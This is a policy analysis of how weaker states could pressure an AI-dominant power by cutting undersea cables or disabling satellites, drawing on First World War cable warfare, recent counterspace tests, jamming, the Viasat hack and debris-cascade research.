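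Other legal remedies have gaps too. Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore have zones that restrict anchoring or fishing near cables, but Opderbeck finds that a state cannot enforce such rules against foreign ships beyond its territorial sea. Treating saboteurs as pirates would allow any navy to seize them. But the usual reading of the treaty limits piracy to attacks by one ship on another for private ends, which excludes attacks on cables and attacks by government agents.

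These rules would constrain an AI-dominant power less than they constrain Finland or Taiwan. Opderbeck observes that a state with enough warships could seize ships suspected of cutting cables anywhere, legally or not, without real consequences, and gives the American seizure of ships carrying Venezuelan oil as an example. In a war, the peacetime limits on boarding merchant ships would matter even less.

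### A few cuts or many at once

Reuters reports that the maritime data company Windward counted at least 11 cables damaged or cut in the Baltic between October 2023 and the end of 2025. That is fewer than the 15 in the often-cited attack on a single corridor, and the damage was spread over more than two years, so crews had time to repair most of it as it happened.

The Eagle S broke several cables in an afternoon. At that rate, an attack on 15 cables would need three ships, and all three would have to succeed. The Fitburg crossed nine cables and broke two, so a planner would need many more ships to be confident of the result. Attacking both sides of the Atlantic would take still more ships, and every additional crew would increase the risk of a leak or a mistake before the attack.

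Surprise would help the attacker. Windward, which sells risk analysis, counted 13,079 vessels "drifting", or moving slowly near seabed infrastructure, in the North Sea in 2025, 52 per cent more than the year before. In the South China Sea region it counted 18,401, a rise of 88 per cent. Windward treats drifting as a way of mapping cables, but totals this large must include many ordinary ships, and a coastguard would struggle to pick out a handful of attackers among them.

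Surveillance of undersea cables can be patchy. In September 2026, a Russian tug towing a barge with an excavator spent about a week near power and telecommunications cables off Denmark. According to The Insider's *Russian tug Sarmat spent nearly a week operating around critical underwater cables*, the Danish authorities learned of it after a member of the public contacted the local council. Nobody has shown that the tug was there for sabotage, but if it had been, it could have damaged the cables before anyone was ready to stop it.

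Once cables started to fail, the defenders would have hours to limit the damage. Finland's Court of Appeal found that only the authorities' intervention kept the Eagle S from cutting more. The Gulf of Finland is narrow and NATO watches it closely, so a response in the open Atlantic might be slower. Even so, ships dragging anchors in several corridors on the same day could not pass for accidents. A state that cut enough cables to hurt a dominant power would lose the deniability that makes small cuts safe, and the stronger navy would be free to respond with force.

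### The first days of a war

Specialised submarines would be vulnerable from the start. Britain has published a picture of GUGI's base at Olenya Guba, in Russia's far north, so an enemy would know where to look for them in port. To reach the Atlantic, submarines based in that region would cross the Bear Gap, the 400 miles of water between Svalbard and mainland Norway. The spring operation suggests that the United States and its allies can find them in these waters. In peacetime the allies had to let the submarines go home, but in a war they could sink them.

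A weaker state could improve its chances by sending submarines to sea during a crisis, before fighting began. Following three submarines once kept hundreds of people busy for a month, and a larger group spread over several oceans would strain even a powerful navy. But their sudden departure would warn the other side.

Nuclear weapons might give the base itself some protection. Russia keeps missile submarines in the same region and could mistake an attack there for a counterforce strike, an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons before it could use them. A dominant power might decide that saving some cables was not worth that risk. A country without nuclear weapons could not count on such restraint.

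There are too many merchant ships to sink in advance, but they would be much less useful for cutting cables after the first attack. A stronger navy could then close the main corridors to enemy ships and search neutral ones, though this would disrupt the large share of world trade that passes through the same waters. A ship dragging an anchor is also slow and easy to find once someone is looking for it.

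Uncrewed vehicles might survive longer, because a state could build many and keep them in different places. There is little public evidence of how well they would work far from home.

If China were the AI-dominant power, the United States would be in a much better position to cut cables than most weaker states. It has deep-sea vessels and a navy that could protect them, at least until China used its lead in AI to gain a naval advantage.

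For most weaker states, distance would be the biggest obstacle to keeping cables broken. Near its own coast, even a small force can frighten repair ships away, as the Houthis' attacks on shipping did in the Red Sea. China could do the same around Taiwan with far greater means. But the two busiest cable corridors are off the coasts of the United States and its allies, along the American East Coast and around the English Channel. A weaker state has the best chance of keeping cables broken near its own coast, where much of the harm would fall on its neighbours.

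## What does the history of cable warfare show?

States have cut one another's undersea cables in wartime since the nineteenth century. The closest precedent for an attack on a dominant power is the First World War, when Britain had the world's largest cable network and strongest navy. Britain cut almost all of Germany's cables within hours of entering the war. Germany attacked British cables for four years but never isolated Britain.

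### The All-Red Line

In the 1890s about two-thirds of the world's undersea cables were British, according to Bateman's *Undersea cables and the vulnerability of American power* (2024). Britain also had most of the ships and expertise needed to lay and repair them. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that 65 per cent of telegraph messages in 1900 went through British-controlled cables, which is close to the American share of data flows today.

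British governments wanted imperial messages to avoid foreign soil, where another state could read or stop them. This led to the All-Red Line, a ring of cables that came ashore only in British territory and was named for the empire's colour on maps. The last link, across the Pacific from Canada to Australia and New Zealand, was completed on 31 October 1902, according to *Our Empire Cables*, an Empire Club speech given soon afterwards.

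The line was less British than its name suggested. In December 1911 members of Parliament complained that a foreign company was taking over the Atlantic cables. Herbert Samuel, the minister responsible, replied that all 13 cables from Britain to North America landed in Canada or Newfoundland. He added that the government had "no anxiety about the position in time of war", according to Hansard's *Atlantic Cable*.

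The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on military strategy, had just finished studying the question. Its *Submarine cable communications in time of war* is dated 11 December 1911, the day before Samuel spoke. That year the committee estimated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, but only five to isolate South Africa. These figures come from Bruton's *British cable telegraphy in World War One*, whose sources include a study of imperial cables by the historian Paul Kennedy. Bruton gives 15 for Canada, though a figure of 11 also circulates. A dominant power's distant partners may therefore be much easier to cut off than its homeland.

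### Germany loses its cables

In 1912 the same committee approved a plan to cut all of Germany's main international cables if war came, as Boyd recounts in *The security of subsea cables*. Just after midnight on 5 August 1914, an officer in Dover received a coded telegram. By 01:52 the officer was at sea aboard the cable ship Alert, and by 03:15 the crew was dragging a hook along the seabed. A few hours later Germany had lost almost all its communications with the outside world, according to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*. Other British operations cut German cables further away, including one between Liberia and Brazil.

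Two of the severed cables ran from the German port of Emden to New York through the Azores. They had carried 826,000 messages between Germany and the United States in 1913, according to Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy* (c. 1922). In 1917 Britain diverted one to run between Cornwall and Halifax, Canada, and France took the other into Brest. The Allies captured about 20,000 nautical miles (37,000 km) of German cable in total. Germany could not send ships to repair its cables because the Royal Navy controlled the sea.

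After the cuts, Germany could reach distant countries only by radio, which anyone could overhear, or through others' cables. Both options helped British intelligence. Germany sent some of its messages through neutral Sweden, but the Swedes used a British-run network, as Arquilla explains in *Securing the Undersea Cable Network*. Britain had stationed censors at cable offices across the empire as the war began. In Britain alone, 180 censors handled 50,000 messages a day, and the whole system examined 80 million during the war.

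The most famous interception came in January 1917, when the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico against the United States. British naval codebreakers deciphered it, and Britain passed it to Washington. Its publication caused outrage, and the United States entered the war that April. Many historians see the telegram as critical to that decision, according to a 2020 chapter from National Defense University Press. Germany's recent return to unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping was another cause.

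Britain could exploit the cuts in this way because it controlled the routes Germany had to use instead. A weaker state that cuts a dominant power's cables today would mostly push the data onto other cables belonging to that power and its allies.

Britain's control of the network may have been less useful as an economic weapon. Arquilla, drawing on the historian Nicholas Lambert, writes that Britain tried in 1914 to use its position in world communications to shut down German trade, but that within months its own economy was suffering as badly as Germany's and it called the effort off. *Failing to Prepare for the Great War?* describes a similar thesis about British war plans as disputed, so the episode is only weak evidence that cable warfare also hurts the attacker.

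### Germany attacks British cables

Germany's best-known attacks were raids on two remote island stations in 1914. In September sailors from a German cruiser landed on Fanning Island and cut the Pacific cable. In November a party from the cruiser Emden landed on the Cocos Islands in the Indian Ocean. The station there had asked for military protection and received none, because the government was relying on the network's spare routes.

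The staff at Cocos had prepared a dummy cable, which the Germans cut. Bruton writes that this allowed traffic through the station to continue, but according to Encyclopedia Britannica, the raiders also cut working cables. The encyclopedia describes neither island's interruption as very serious or lengthy, but gives no number of days. The station had sent an alarm, and an Australian cruiser came and destroyed the Emden.

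The encyclopedia lists these raids as the only enemy interference with Allied cables, but later research found a much larger campaign. Germany cut cables in the Baltic and Black Seas to isolate Russia from its allies. From 1915 it also attacked the cables across the North Sea between Britain and neutral countries. Britain controlled those waters well enough to repair the damage, so Boyd describes the result as disruption rather than permanent loss.

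Britain replaced the lost Russian connection with a cable from Scotland to Russia's Arctic coast, laid in winter darkness through waters where German submarines were hunting. Another British ship, the Telconia, made 75 repairs and laid 24 new lines around the British Isles. The navy began to escort cable ships as the submarine threat grew, but escorts could not protect them from mines, one of which sank the cable ship Monarch. Many worn-out cables stayed out of service for much of the war because Britain had too few repair ships and did not want to expose slow vessels to attack.

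At first Germany left the transatlantic cables alone because it judged that cutting them would harm its own communications as much as the Allies'. It changed its mind after the United States joined the war, and in the final year its submarines tried to sever every cable across the Atlantic. They cut many, but never enough at one time to break the connection. Porcellacchia and colleagues describe these attacks as increasingly effective, with military, diplomatic and commercial messages competing for the remaining capacity.

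This late campaign should worry a dominant power more than the island raids, because it suggests that a navy unable to control the surface can still wear down a cable network if it has enough submarines and time. But Germany had one of the world's best submarine fleets and several years of practice, which few weaker states could match.

Germany largely refrained from attacking Allied cables in the Second World War. Boyd reports that German planners expected little benefit because of British dominance in the Atlantic and Mediterranean and better repair methods. This is close to a case of deterrence by denial, though shortwave radio had also made cables less valuable as targets.

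### Who cuts cables

Porcellacchia and colleagues identified more than 250 incidents since 1850 in which someone cut or sabotaged an international cable, or tried to. They focused on 147 verified cases from three wars: 19 from the Spanish-American War of 1898, 67 from the First World War and 61 from the Second. Great powers, notably Britain and the United States, did most of the cutting.

The records may exaggerate this pattern. Many of them are war diaries and reports from large navies, so attacks by small states could more easily be missing. But strong navies also have more ships that can reach an enemy's cables, and they can better protect the crews that cut them.

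The US Navy had planned its 1898 campaign against Spain two years earlier, and the campaign took place in waters close to the United States. American forces cut every cable between Cuba and Spain except the one through Florida, which American censors controlled at Key West. Spain lost contact with its commanders in Cuba and Puerto Rico. The cables that American forces cut included some with British and French owners.

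In the world wars, Britain and Germany each targeted the other's most important telegraph cables. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimated how much of each country's traffic went through each cable and compared these estimates with the record of cuts. A cable whose share of the traffic was one standard deviation higher was more than twice as likely to be cut by the enemy in a given year. Even so, the two navies targeted only about 15 per cent of the cables in the sample. A British cable was about a third as likely to be cut in any year as a German one.

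The paper includes no case of a weaker state winning a concession by threatening to cut cables. Until 1945, states cut cables almost exclusively to hinder enemies they were already fighting. A successful private threat might have left no trace in naval records, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that such threats fail. Still, the claim that cables can provide leverage lacks a clear precedent.

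### How rivals responded

Two events soon after the Cuban campaign alarmed other governments. Later in 1898, British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan. The British had a telegraph line to London and did not let the French use it. The British commander reported selectively bad news about the French expedition's condition, which contributed to France's decision to withdraw. In 1899, at the start of the Boer War in South Africa, Britain banned telegrams in code or foreign languages south of Aden unless they went through London for approval. France and Germany lost free communication with their own African colonies and protested.

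Rivals then built their own cables. Germany, which had laid almost none before 1899, subsidised a national network and opened a direct line from Emden to New York in 1900. France also paid for new lines, and the United States concentrated on the Pacific, where it had just acquired Hawaii, Guam and the Philippines. Many of the new cables followed routes that Britain had dominated.

To see whether this was part of a longer pattern, Porcellacchia and colleagues compared the length of new cable in each corridor from 1850 to 2025 with the number of military threats between states. They averaged the threats over five years, because cables take time to build, and controlled for the traffic each corridor was likely to attract. One additional threat anywhere in the world was associated with about 6 per cent more new cable. When the dominant power made the threat, the increase was about 13 per cent.

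These results are correlations, and other things that encouraged construction may have coincided with the rise in worldwide tension. A second comparison, covering 12 major cable-owning powers, is more persuasive because it separates the dominant power's friends from its rivals. When the worldwide number of threats rose by about eight, countries on bad terms with the dominant power built 122 per cent more cable, compared with 47 per cent more for countries on good terms.

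New cables gave these countries independence in peacetime, but they could not protect Germany in wartime. Britain cut the line from Emden to New York, along with others, on the first day of the war. A weaker state that feels exposed to an AI-dominant power's network could make the same mistake by building cables without a way to defend or repair them.

### How far the comparison holds

The number of cable routes to Britain has changed little since 1911, when an enemy would have had to make 49 cuts to isolate the country. Great Britain had 60 international cables in 2023. The ability to repair cables in wartime still depends on control of the sea. In both respects, Britain's experience is encouraging for a modern dominant power.

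Modern cables carry far more traffic than telegraph cables did. During the First World War the Pacific cable carried about 26,000 words a day. At six characters a word and eight bits a character, a modern cable with a capacity of 500 Tbps could send all of them in about 2.5 billionths of a second. A government that had lost most of its telegraph cables could still send its most urgent orders over one that survived. A modern government could probably do the same, but one cable could not carry the data of a large economy. The telegraph wars are therefore a better guide to whether a dominant power could keep command of its forces than to how much economic damage it would suffer.

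Commerce depended on the telegraph and suffered even though the British network survived. Government messages, worn-out cables and a ban on private codes, which businesses used to shorten their messages, caused delays of days and sometimes weeks on important routes. Encyclopedia Britannica mentions a firm that normally sent 40 telegrams a week for about £40, when the same messages in plain English would have cost about £320. Britain tolerated this because it was fighting a major war. An AI-dominant power might tolerate less if the dispute concerned something it could easily give up.

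A dominant power can also have few spare routes. In the late 1950s only five cables, supplemented by radio, carried most long-distance messages between North America and Europe, including orders for nuclear forces. Soviet trawlers cut them in 1959 and 1960, bringing communications to a standstill, according to Bateman. Radio was unreliable, and American, British and Canadian intelligence officials could not tell whether the cuts were deliberate. The United States and Canada sent naval patrols to chase trawlers away from the cables off Newfoundland, and the allies laid more cables. In the mid-1960s the United States also began launching communications satellites, which within a decade carried just over a third of its military's long-distance messages.

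## How many satellites could a weaker state disable one at a time?

Many states can interfere with a satellite's signals, but very few can destroy the satellite. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) uses public information to survey 13 countries that have or are developing counterspace weapons: the United States, Russia, China, India, Australia, France, Germany, Iran, Israel, Japan, North Korea, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Victoria Samson, one of the report's editors, said in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) that only the United States, Russia, China and India have carried out destructive tests against satellites. Nearly all 13 have some form of electronic warfare, which includes jamming. In recent wars, states have used only methods that leave the spacecraft intact.

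The foundation sorts the weapons into ground-launched missiles, orbital weapons, directed energy (such as lasers), electronic warfare and cyberattack. Missiles, orbital weapons and lasers attack satellites directly, usually one at a time. Jamming and cyberattack can cut off many users without damaging anything in space.

### Missiles fired from the ground

An anti-satellite missile flies up to a point on the satellite's path and hits the satellite there. It doesn't have to enter orbit, but it needs very accurate tracking because a satellite in low Earth orbit moves at more than 7 km a second.

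China destroyed one of its own weather satellites this way in 2007. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026), China has since developed the test weapon into a working system for use against satellites in low orbits. Russia destroyed an old Soviet satellite in November 2021.

Higher orbits are much harder to reach. In 2013 China launched an object that climbed to 30,000 km, well above the navigation satellites and most of the way to geostationary orbit. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thinks this was probably a missile that could destroy geostationary satellites. In its latest assessment, published in October 2026, the DIA expects China to deploy missiles against satellites in low, medium and high orbits, according to The Tribune's *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026). A missile needs hours to reach geostationary orbit, so the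 target's owner might have time to move it.

Each missile destroys one satellite at most. The DIA also notes that the wreckage would endanger China's own satellites and those of neutral countries.

### Weapons already in orbit

Other weapons are stationed in orbit, where they can approach a satellite and ram, grab, shoot at or jam it. Repair craft need the same capabilities, so an operator's intentions are hard to judge. In 2022 China's SJ-21 satellite towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way, and it could presumably do the same to a working one. France, Germany, India and Japan are planning or considering "bodyguard" satellites to protect their most valuable spacecraft, but Samson pointed out that a bodyguard could also attack.

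Governments said much more in public about such weapons in autumn 2026, and openly did much more with them. On 14 September the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" for defending its forces. *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons* (Stassis, 2026) calls this the most direct public acknowledgement by an American official so far. Meink would not say what the weapons were, how many there were or when they were launched. Cook reports that a military spokesperson said they included "kinetic and non-kinetic" types, which means that some can strike a target physically. Experts quoted in Mint's *Is the orbit next battlefield?* thought they were more likely to be jammers.

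A month later a Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2612, moved close to ICEYE-X36, a radar satellite registered in the United States. Its owner, the Finnish company ICEYE, supplies images to Ukraine's armed forces, though it is unclear whether this satellite takes any of them. Russia had told international regulators in 2025 that it considered European satellites helping Ukraine's military legitimate targets.

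Cosmos 2612's approach took more than two weeks, according to Defense News' *‘The West can’t stop me’* (2026). On 15 and 16 October it went from over 200 miles (320 km) away to about 3 miles (5 km), then moved closer and stayed for the weekend. The National Wales' *Russian satellite closes in on US radar asset aiding Ukraine* (2026) gives estimates of the closest distance ranging from 500 metres to less than 30 metres. The space historian Jonathan McDowell believes that no active satellite in low orbit had previously pulled alongside another without the owner's approval.

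American officials told the United Nations that the behaviour looked like a weapons operation. Eckel's *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby* reports that Russia dismissed American claims as "absurd" without addressing the manoeuvre. Two related Russian spacecraft later began moving towards another Western satellite, according to UA.News' *Russian satellite may have rehearsed attack on ICEYE satellite*.

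China tested a weapon in low Earth orbit in late October, according to four anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*. One source said the weapon was part of a system that could hit another satellite with a missile or projectile. China had launched the weapon months earlier, and the test left no dangerous debris. The Pentagon confirmed that it knew of the test, while the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of it. Outsiders have too few details to tell whether the weapon would work against a satellite that tried to evade it.

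The Russian approach is better evidence of what orbital weapons can do, because commercial trackers watched it. It took a long time and threatened one satellite. ICEYE had moved its satellite after earlier Russian manoeuvres, and the Russians apparently adjusted in response. A spacecraft can get close without using much fuel only if it already shares its target's orbital plane, and Clayton Swope of CSIS considers that alignment the most worrying sign.

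Orbital weapons are also scarce. At the end of 2025, the Space Force counted four Russian satellites with a counterspace role, according to SpaceNews' *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems* (2026). An enemy can track and attack these weapons like any other satellite, so a weaker state might feel pressure to use them in the first minutes of a war, before it lost them.

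### Lasers and microwaves

A ground-based laser can dazzle a satellite's camera for a moment or, with more power, damage it permanently. China has several of these lasers, and the DIA thinks that by the late 2020s China may have stronger ones that can threaten satellites in higher orbits, and may also have similar weapons in space. Since 2018 Russia has given its Peresvet laser to five missile divisions to hide their launchers from satellites.

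Lasers need a clear sky and a target within view. Today's lasers are most useful against satellites that take pictures, because communications satellites have no cameras to blind.

High-power microwave weapons would instead damage a satellite's electronics with a burst of radio energy. Ron Lerch, a senior enlisted adviser on intelligence in the Space Force, told a conference in March 2026 about a Chinese research paper on a ground-based version. One such weapon could fire repeatedly, so it would be far better than missiles for attacking a large constellation. China's new five-year plan includes work on these weapons, Lerch said in Defense Daily's *Directed Energy Systems, Stealth Satellites Areas Of Concern In Chinese Roadmap*. But research papers and plans are weak evidence of a working weapon, and nobody has publicly shown one disabling a satellite in orbit.

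### Halving a large constellation

Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026) counts 11,177 active Starlink satellites on 26 November 2026, out of 17,316 active satellites. Suppose a constellation has 10,000 satellites and an attacker wants to destroy half of them. If each interceptor destroys one satellite, the attacker needs 5,000.

Meanwhile, the owner would be launching replacements. SpaceX launched 3,180 Starlink satellites in 2025, according to Forrester's *SpaceX* (2026). At that rate, it would replace 5,000 in about 19 months.

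The launch rate has since fallen. Counts in Orbital Radar's *How Many Starlink Satellites Are in Orbit?* (2026) and Mediasat's *Starlink налічує понад 10 тисяч активних супутників на орбіті* (2026) imply that SpaceX launched about 2,200 satellites between January and mid-November 2026, or roughly 2,500 a year. That rate would extend the rebuilding to two years. Wall (2026), in *A vision of the future*, reports that SpaceX launched no Starlink satellites in November on its usual rocket, the Falcon 9. The company has begun launching a newer version of the satellite on its much larger Starship, so launching fewer satellites need not mean less capacity.

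Old satellites also need replacing. *«Старлинкопад» продолжается* (2026) reports that 57 Starlinks left orbit in November. If the owner kept losing 57 a month, rebuilding would take about two years at the 2025 launch rate and nearly three at the 2026 rate.

These times are long compared with most crises. At the 2025 rate, a month of launches would restore only about 265 satellites. In a short war, the constellation's main protection would be its size. Even after losing half its satellites, the owner would have 5,000 left, over 13 times as many as China had launched by June 2026 for its two planned rival constellations. Each satellite circles the planet, so the losses would weaken service everywhere without leaving a permanent gap over one region.

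An attacker with 100 missiles would destroy 1 per cent of the constellation, and SpaceX could replace the losses in under two weeks. In a long war, the attacker would have to destroy seven to nine satellites every day just to offset new launches.

Lerch argues that the "cost curve" is too steep for an attacker that uses a multimillion-dollar missile to destroy one satellite among a thousand. Each missile would indeed remove little of the network's service, but it might well cost less than the satellite it destroys. Satellites for the US military's low-orbit communications network cost about $15 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Multi-Orbit SATCOM Is More Resilient*. The harder problem for a weaker state is to build, hide and fire thousands of missiles while a stronger enemy attacks the launchers.

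If a single working microwave weapon could disable a passing satellite every ten minutes, it would disable 5,000 in about five weeks. That rate is hypothetical, and the weapon would sit on the ground, where the other side could bomb it. Still, large numbers protect a constellation only while each shot can disable no more than one satellite and uses up an expensive weapon.

### Halving a small group in high orbit

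Navigation and missile-warning satellites are far fewer. GPS uses about 30, and only a handful are needed to watch for missile launches from geostationary orbit. Governments order such satellites a few at a time and may wait years for delivery. The table compares these two small groups with a large constellation. The figures for missile-warning satellites and the replacement rates for both small groups are illustrative round numbers.

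| | Large constellation | Navigation satellites | Missile-warning satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in orbit | 10,000 | 30 | 6 |
| Hits needed to halve it | 5,000 | 15 | 3 |
| Replacements launched each year | 3,180 | 3 | 1 |
| Time to replace the losses | 19 months | 5 years | 3 years |

Even if half the missiles missed, 30 would be enough to halve the navigation system and six to halve the missile-warning group. A great power could plausibly build that many. China's satellites would be similarly vulnerable if it became the AI-dominant power. Its BeiDou navigation system has 49 satellites, so the United States would need 25 hits to halve it.

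Most weaker states could not disable navigation or missile-warning satellites because they lack weapons that can reach high orbit. A navigation system that lost half its satellites would still be partly useful. A receiver needs signals from at least four satellites, so users in many places would lose their position for only part of the day. Many civilian receivers can also use other countries' navigation systems. Losing missile-warning satellites would be more serious because each one watches a large part of the Earth and few others could take over.

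America's few advanced spy satellites are good targets too. They fly in low orbit, within range of the missiles that China and Russia already have.

Chinese forces seem to have drawn similar conclusions. The Washington Times (2024) reports that one of their exercises involved interfering with American missile-warning satellites in geostationary orbit. According to the DIA, Chinese military researchers consider space weapons a more flexible and credible means of coercion than nuclear weapons, partly because an attacker can choose to disrupt a satellite temporarily or destroy it. To make a threat, a state could start by briefly dazzling or jamming one valuable satellite and hold its missiles in reserve.

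A weaker state's opportunity to disable satellites one at a time may shrink, because the US military is spreading some of its communications over hundreds of cheaper satellites in low orbit, and other services could follow.

### Jamming signals

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a satellite or receiver is using. In spoofing, a related technique, the attacker sends a false signal that the receiver mistakes for the real one. Satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a fairly low-power transmitter nearby can drown them out.

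Having more satellites does little to protect a constellation's users against jamming. Lerch described Chinese papers from 2025 on using drones to fill an area with radio noise. Anyone inside the area would lose service regardless of which network they used.

Jamming is also the only method that countries without a large space programme already use. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* summarises the Secure World Foundation's findings. Russia has a wide range of jammers and a lot of practice using them, and its interference with GPS around the Baltic has disrupted civil aviation. North Korea can jam GPS over a limited area but has never shown that it can interfere with satellite communications. China probably has substantial capabilities, though there is no public evidence that it has used them in military operations.

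*The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that Iran spoofed Starlink terminals during protests in January 2026 and briefly knocked its own population offline. Iran did this without being able to hit a single Starlink satellite.

Jamming works only at short range. Broadband Breakfast's *Inside Russia’s and China’s Potential Plots to Take Down Starlink* (2026) describes a Russian system that disrupts Starlink within about 2.5 km and can jam only one satellite at a time. Each jammer covers roughly 20 square kilometres, so an area the size of Taiwan would need at least 1,800 of them, and the United States would need about half a million. A jammer also reveals its position whenever it transmits, which makes it easy to attack.

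Jamming therefore suits deterrence by denial much better than deterrence by punishment. A weaker state could use it to make an invasion of its own territory harder, because the invaders would have to bring their terminals and receivers within range. Jamming could not do much to people on another continent.

Losing satellite service can severely weaken an army in battle. In autumn 2026 SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, reportedly slowed the military version of Starlink in Ukraine on White House orders, which made some Ukrainian air-defence weapons useless. An army might suffer a similar loss if an enemy jammed its terminals.

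SpaceX has also shown that an operator can adapt quickly. When Russian troops began using Starlink, Ukraine and SpaceX set up a register of approved terminals and disabled the rest. SpaceX also cut the connection of any terminal moving faster than 75 km an hour, which stopped Russian drones from using Starlink. Musk said in February 2026 that the steps seemed to have worked.

Samson told Broadband Breakfast that in Russia's position she would keep jamming Starlink, because jamming works today and the alternatives may not.

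### Ground stations and the Viasat attack

The ground stations that control satellites are fixed, and an attacker can disable them with ordinary missiles, by sabotage or by cutting the cables that serve them, as at Svalbard. Starlink has many stations, and its satellites can pass data to one another by laser, so losing one or two stations would matter little. A small group of high-orbit satellites may rely on a handful of control sites and so have fewer alternatives if some fail.

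The most important ground stations are often on the territory of the dominant power or its allies. Bombing one would kill people and look like the start of a wider war, whereas destroying an uncrewed satellite need not kill anyone. A hacker can reach the stations' equipment from another country.

The best-known example is the attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, on 24 February 2022. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, hackers who had broken into the ground network for Viasat's European broadband service sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A German wind-turbine maker lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines. The satellite was unharmed. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia.

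It is less clear how much the attack helped Russia's invasion. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but later said the armed forces had relied mainly on landlines. Viasat sent nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

Such attacks have since become common. Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations against the space sector as part of the war between February 2022 and March 2025. The operations targeted 72 organisations on both sides. Some were inept. In 2022 a pro-Russian group called for an attack on ICEYE but gave its followers the address of a European Space Agency website.

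Cyberattack is also part of a plan against Starlink in leaked slides from a November 2023 meeting between Russian and Chinese military specialists, which Broadband Breakfast describes. The plan began with diplomatic pressure, moved on to claiming radio frequencies and orbital positions, and ended with destroying satellites, a stage that was to start with malware. Starlink would be a difficult target for hackers, because SpaceX has paid outside researchers since 2022 to find weaknesses.

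A successful hack can disable tens of thousands of terminals at once, far more than a weaker state could disable by shooting at satellites. But hacking is hard to use as leverage, because the state would have to show that it could get into the network to make its threat convincing, and the owner would then look for the flaw and fix it.

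## Could debris or a nuclear explosion make low orbits unusable?

A weaker state that cannot shoot down thousands of satellites might instead try to make their orbits unusable by scattering debris or setting off a nuclear weapon there. Debris would probably take decades to make an orbit unusable, and at the altitude where most Starlink satellites fly, air drag would clear much of it within a few years. A nuclear explosion could disable nearly every satellite in low Earth orbit within weeks, but the attacker would lose its own satellites there too.

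### How a debris cascade works

In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA described how collisions between satellites could gradually form a belt of debris around the Earth. Each collision produces fragments, which can hit other satellites and produce more. This chain of collisions is a debris cascade, better known as the Kessler syndrome.

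The collision rate rises much faster than the number of objects. Among N objects there are N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that could collide, so doubling the number of objects makes about four times as many pairs. *The Kessler Syndrome* (Kessler, 2009) applied this rule to the catalogue of tracked objects, which had grown from 3,866 in the 1978 paper to about 13,000. The expected rate of catastrophic collisions had risen from one every 77 years to one every eight.

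Objects in low orbit typically collide at about 10 km a second. *The Kessler Syndrome*, a conference paper by Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, reports that a fragment at that speed can shatter a satellite 1,250 times its mass. A 1 kg fragment could therefore destroy a satellite weighing more than a tonne. One such break-up produces 90 to 100 fragments large enough to shatter another satellite of the same size.

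The thin air hundreds of kilometres up counteracts the cascade by slowing fragments until they fall and burn up. While satellites are sparse, this drag removes fragments faster than collisions create them. Above a critical density, debris accumulates even if the number of satellites stays the same.

Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, distinguishes between "unstable" orbits, where the number of fragments grows and then levels off, and "runaway" orbits, where it would grow without limit given infinite time. With the satellites and other large objects in orbit in February 1999, only regions near 900 km and 1,400 km had passed the runaway threshold. By March 2025, the whole range from 520 to 1,000 km had passed it, including Starlink's main altitude of about 550 km.

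The 2025 result assumes that no satellite can steer, which Lewis thinks is probably too pessimistic. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) reports that Starlink satellites made 148,696 manoeuvres to avoid collisions between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. But an unlucky run of collisions can start a cascade even below the critical density, according to the mathematical model in *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026).

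Lewis also assessed 16 planned or existing constellations as if each were alone in orbit. Six of them, including China's Guowang with almost 13,000 planned satellites, might each cause runaway debris growth. Competition to build constellations could therefore spoil low orbits without any attack.

### How long a cascade would take

Kessler wrote in 2009 that the term "Kessler syndrome" was never meant to describe something that happens in days or months. Kessler and colleagues thought that, at the density of objects in orbit when they wrote, even a significant change in the amount of small debris would take decades. Popular accounts often describe a cascade that closes space almost at once. Kessler and colleagues single out a Japanese animated series in which billions of fragments quickly cut the Earth off from space.

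Low orbit is far more crowded now, but Thiele and colleagues still expect a cascade to develop over decades to centuries. They compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill. It would do serious damage, but satellites would continue to operate at a higher risk.

The same researchers keep a "CRASH Clock", which measures how much low orbit depends on steering. It gives the expected time, if every satellite stopped manoeuvring, until two objects pass close enough that they might collide. That time fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. An attack that left operators unable to control their satellites could thus lead to a collision within days. The clock does not measure when a cascade would begin, and its value depends on the distance that counts as close. With smaller distances, the June 2025 figure was 23 days.

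*Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates what might happen if almost all satellites lost the ability to steer. The researchers expected about 19 collisions in the first year, compared with one if the satellites had kept working, and 26 over ten years, compared with 12. The collision rate fell after the first year because drag pulled many of the dead satellites out of orbit. A runaway cascade of collisions remained possible, but it would unfold over centuries.

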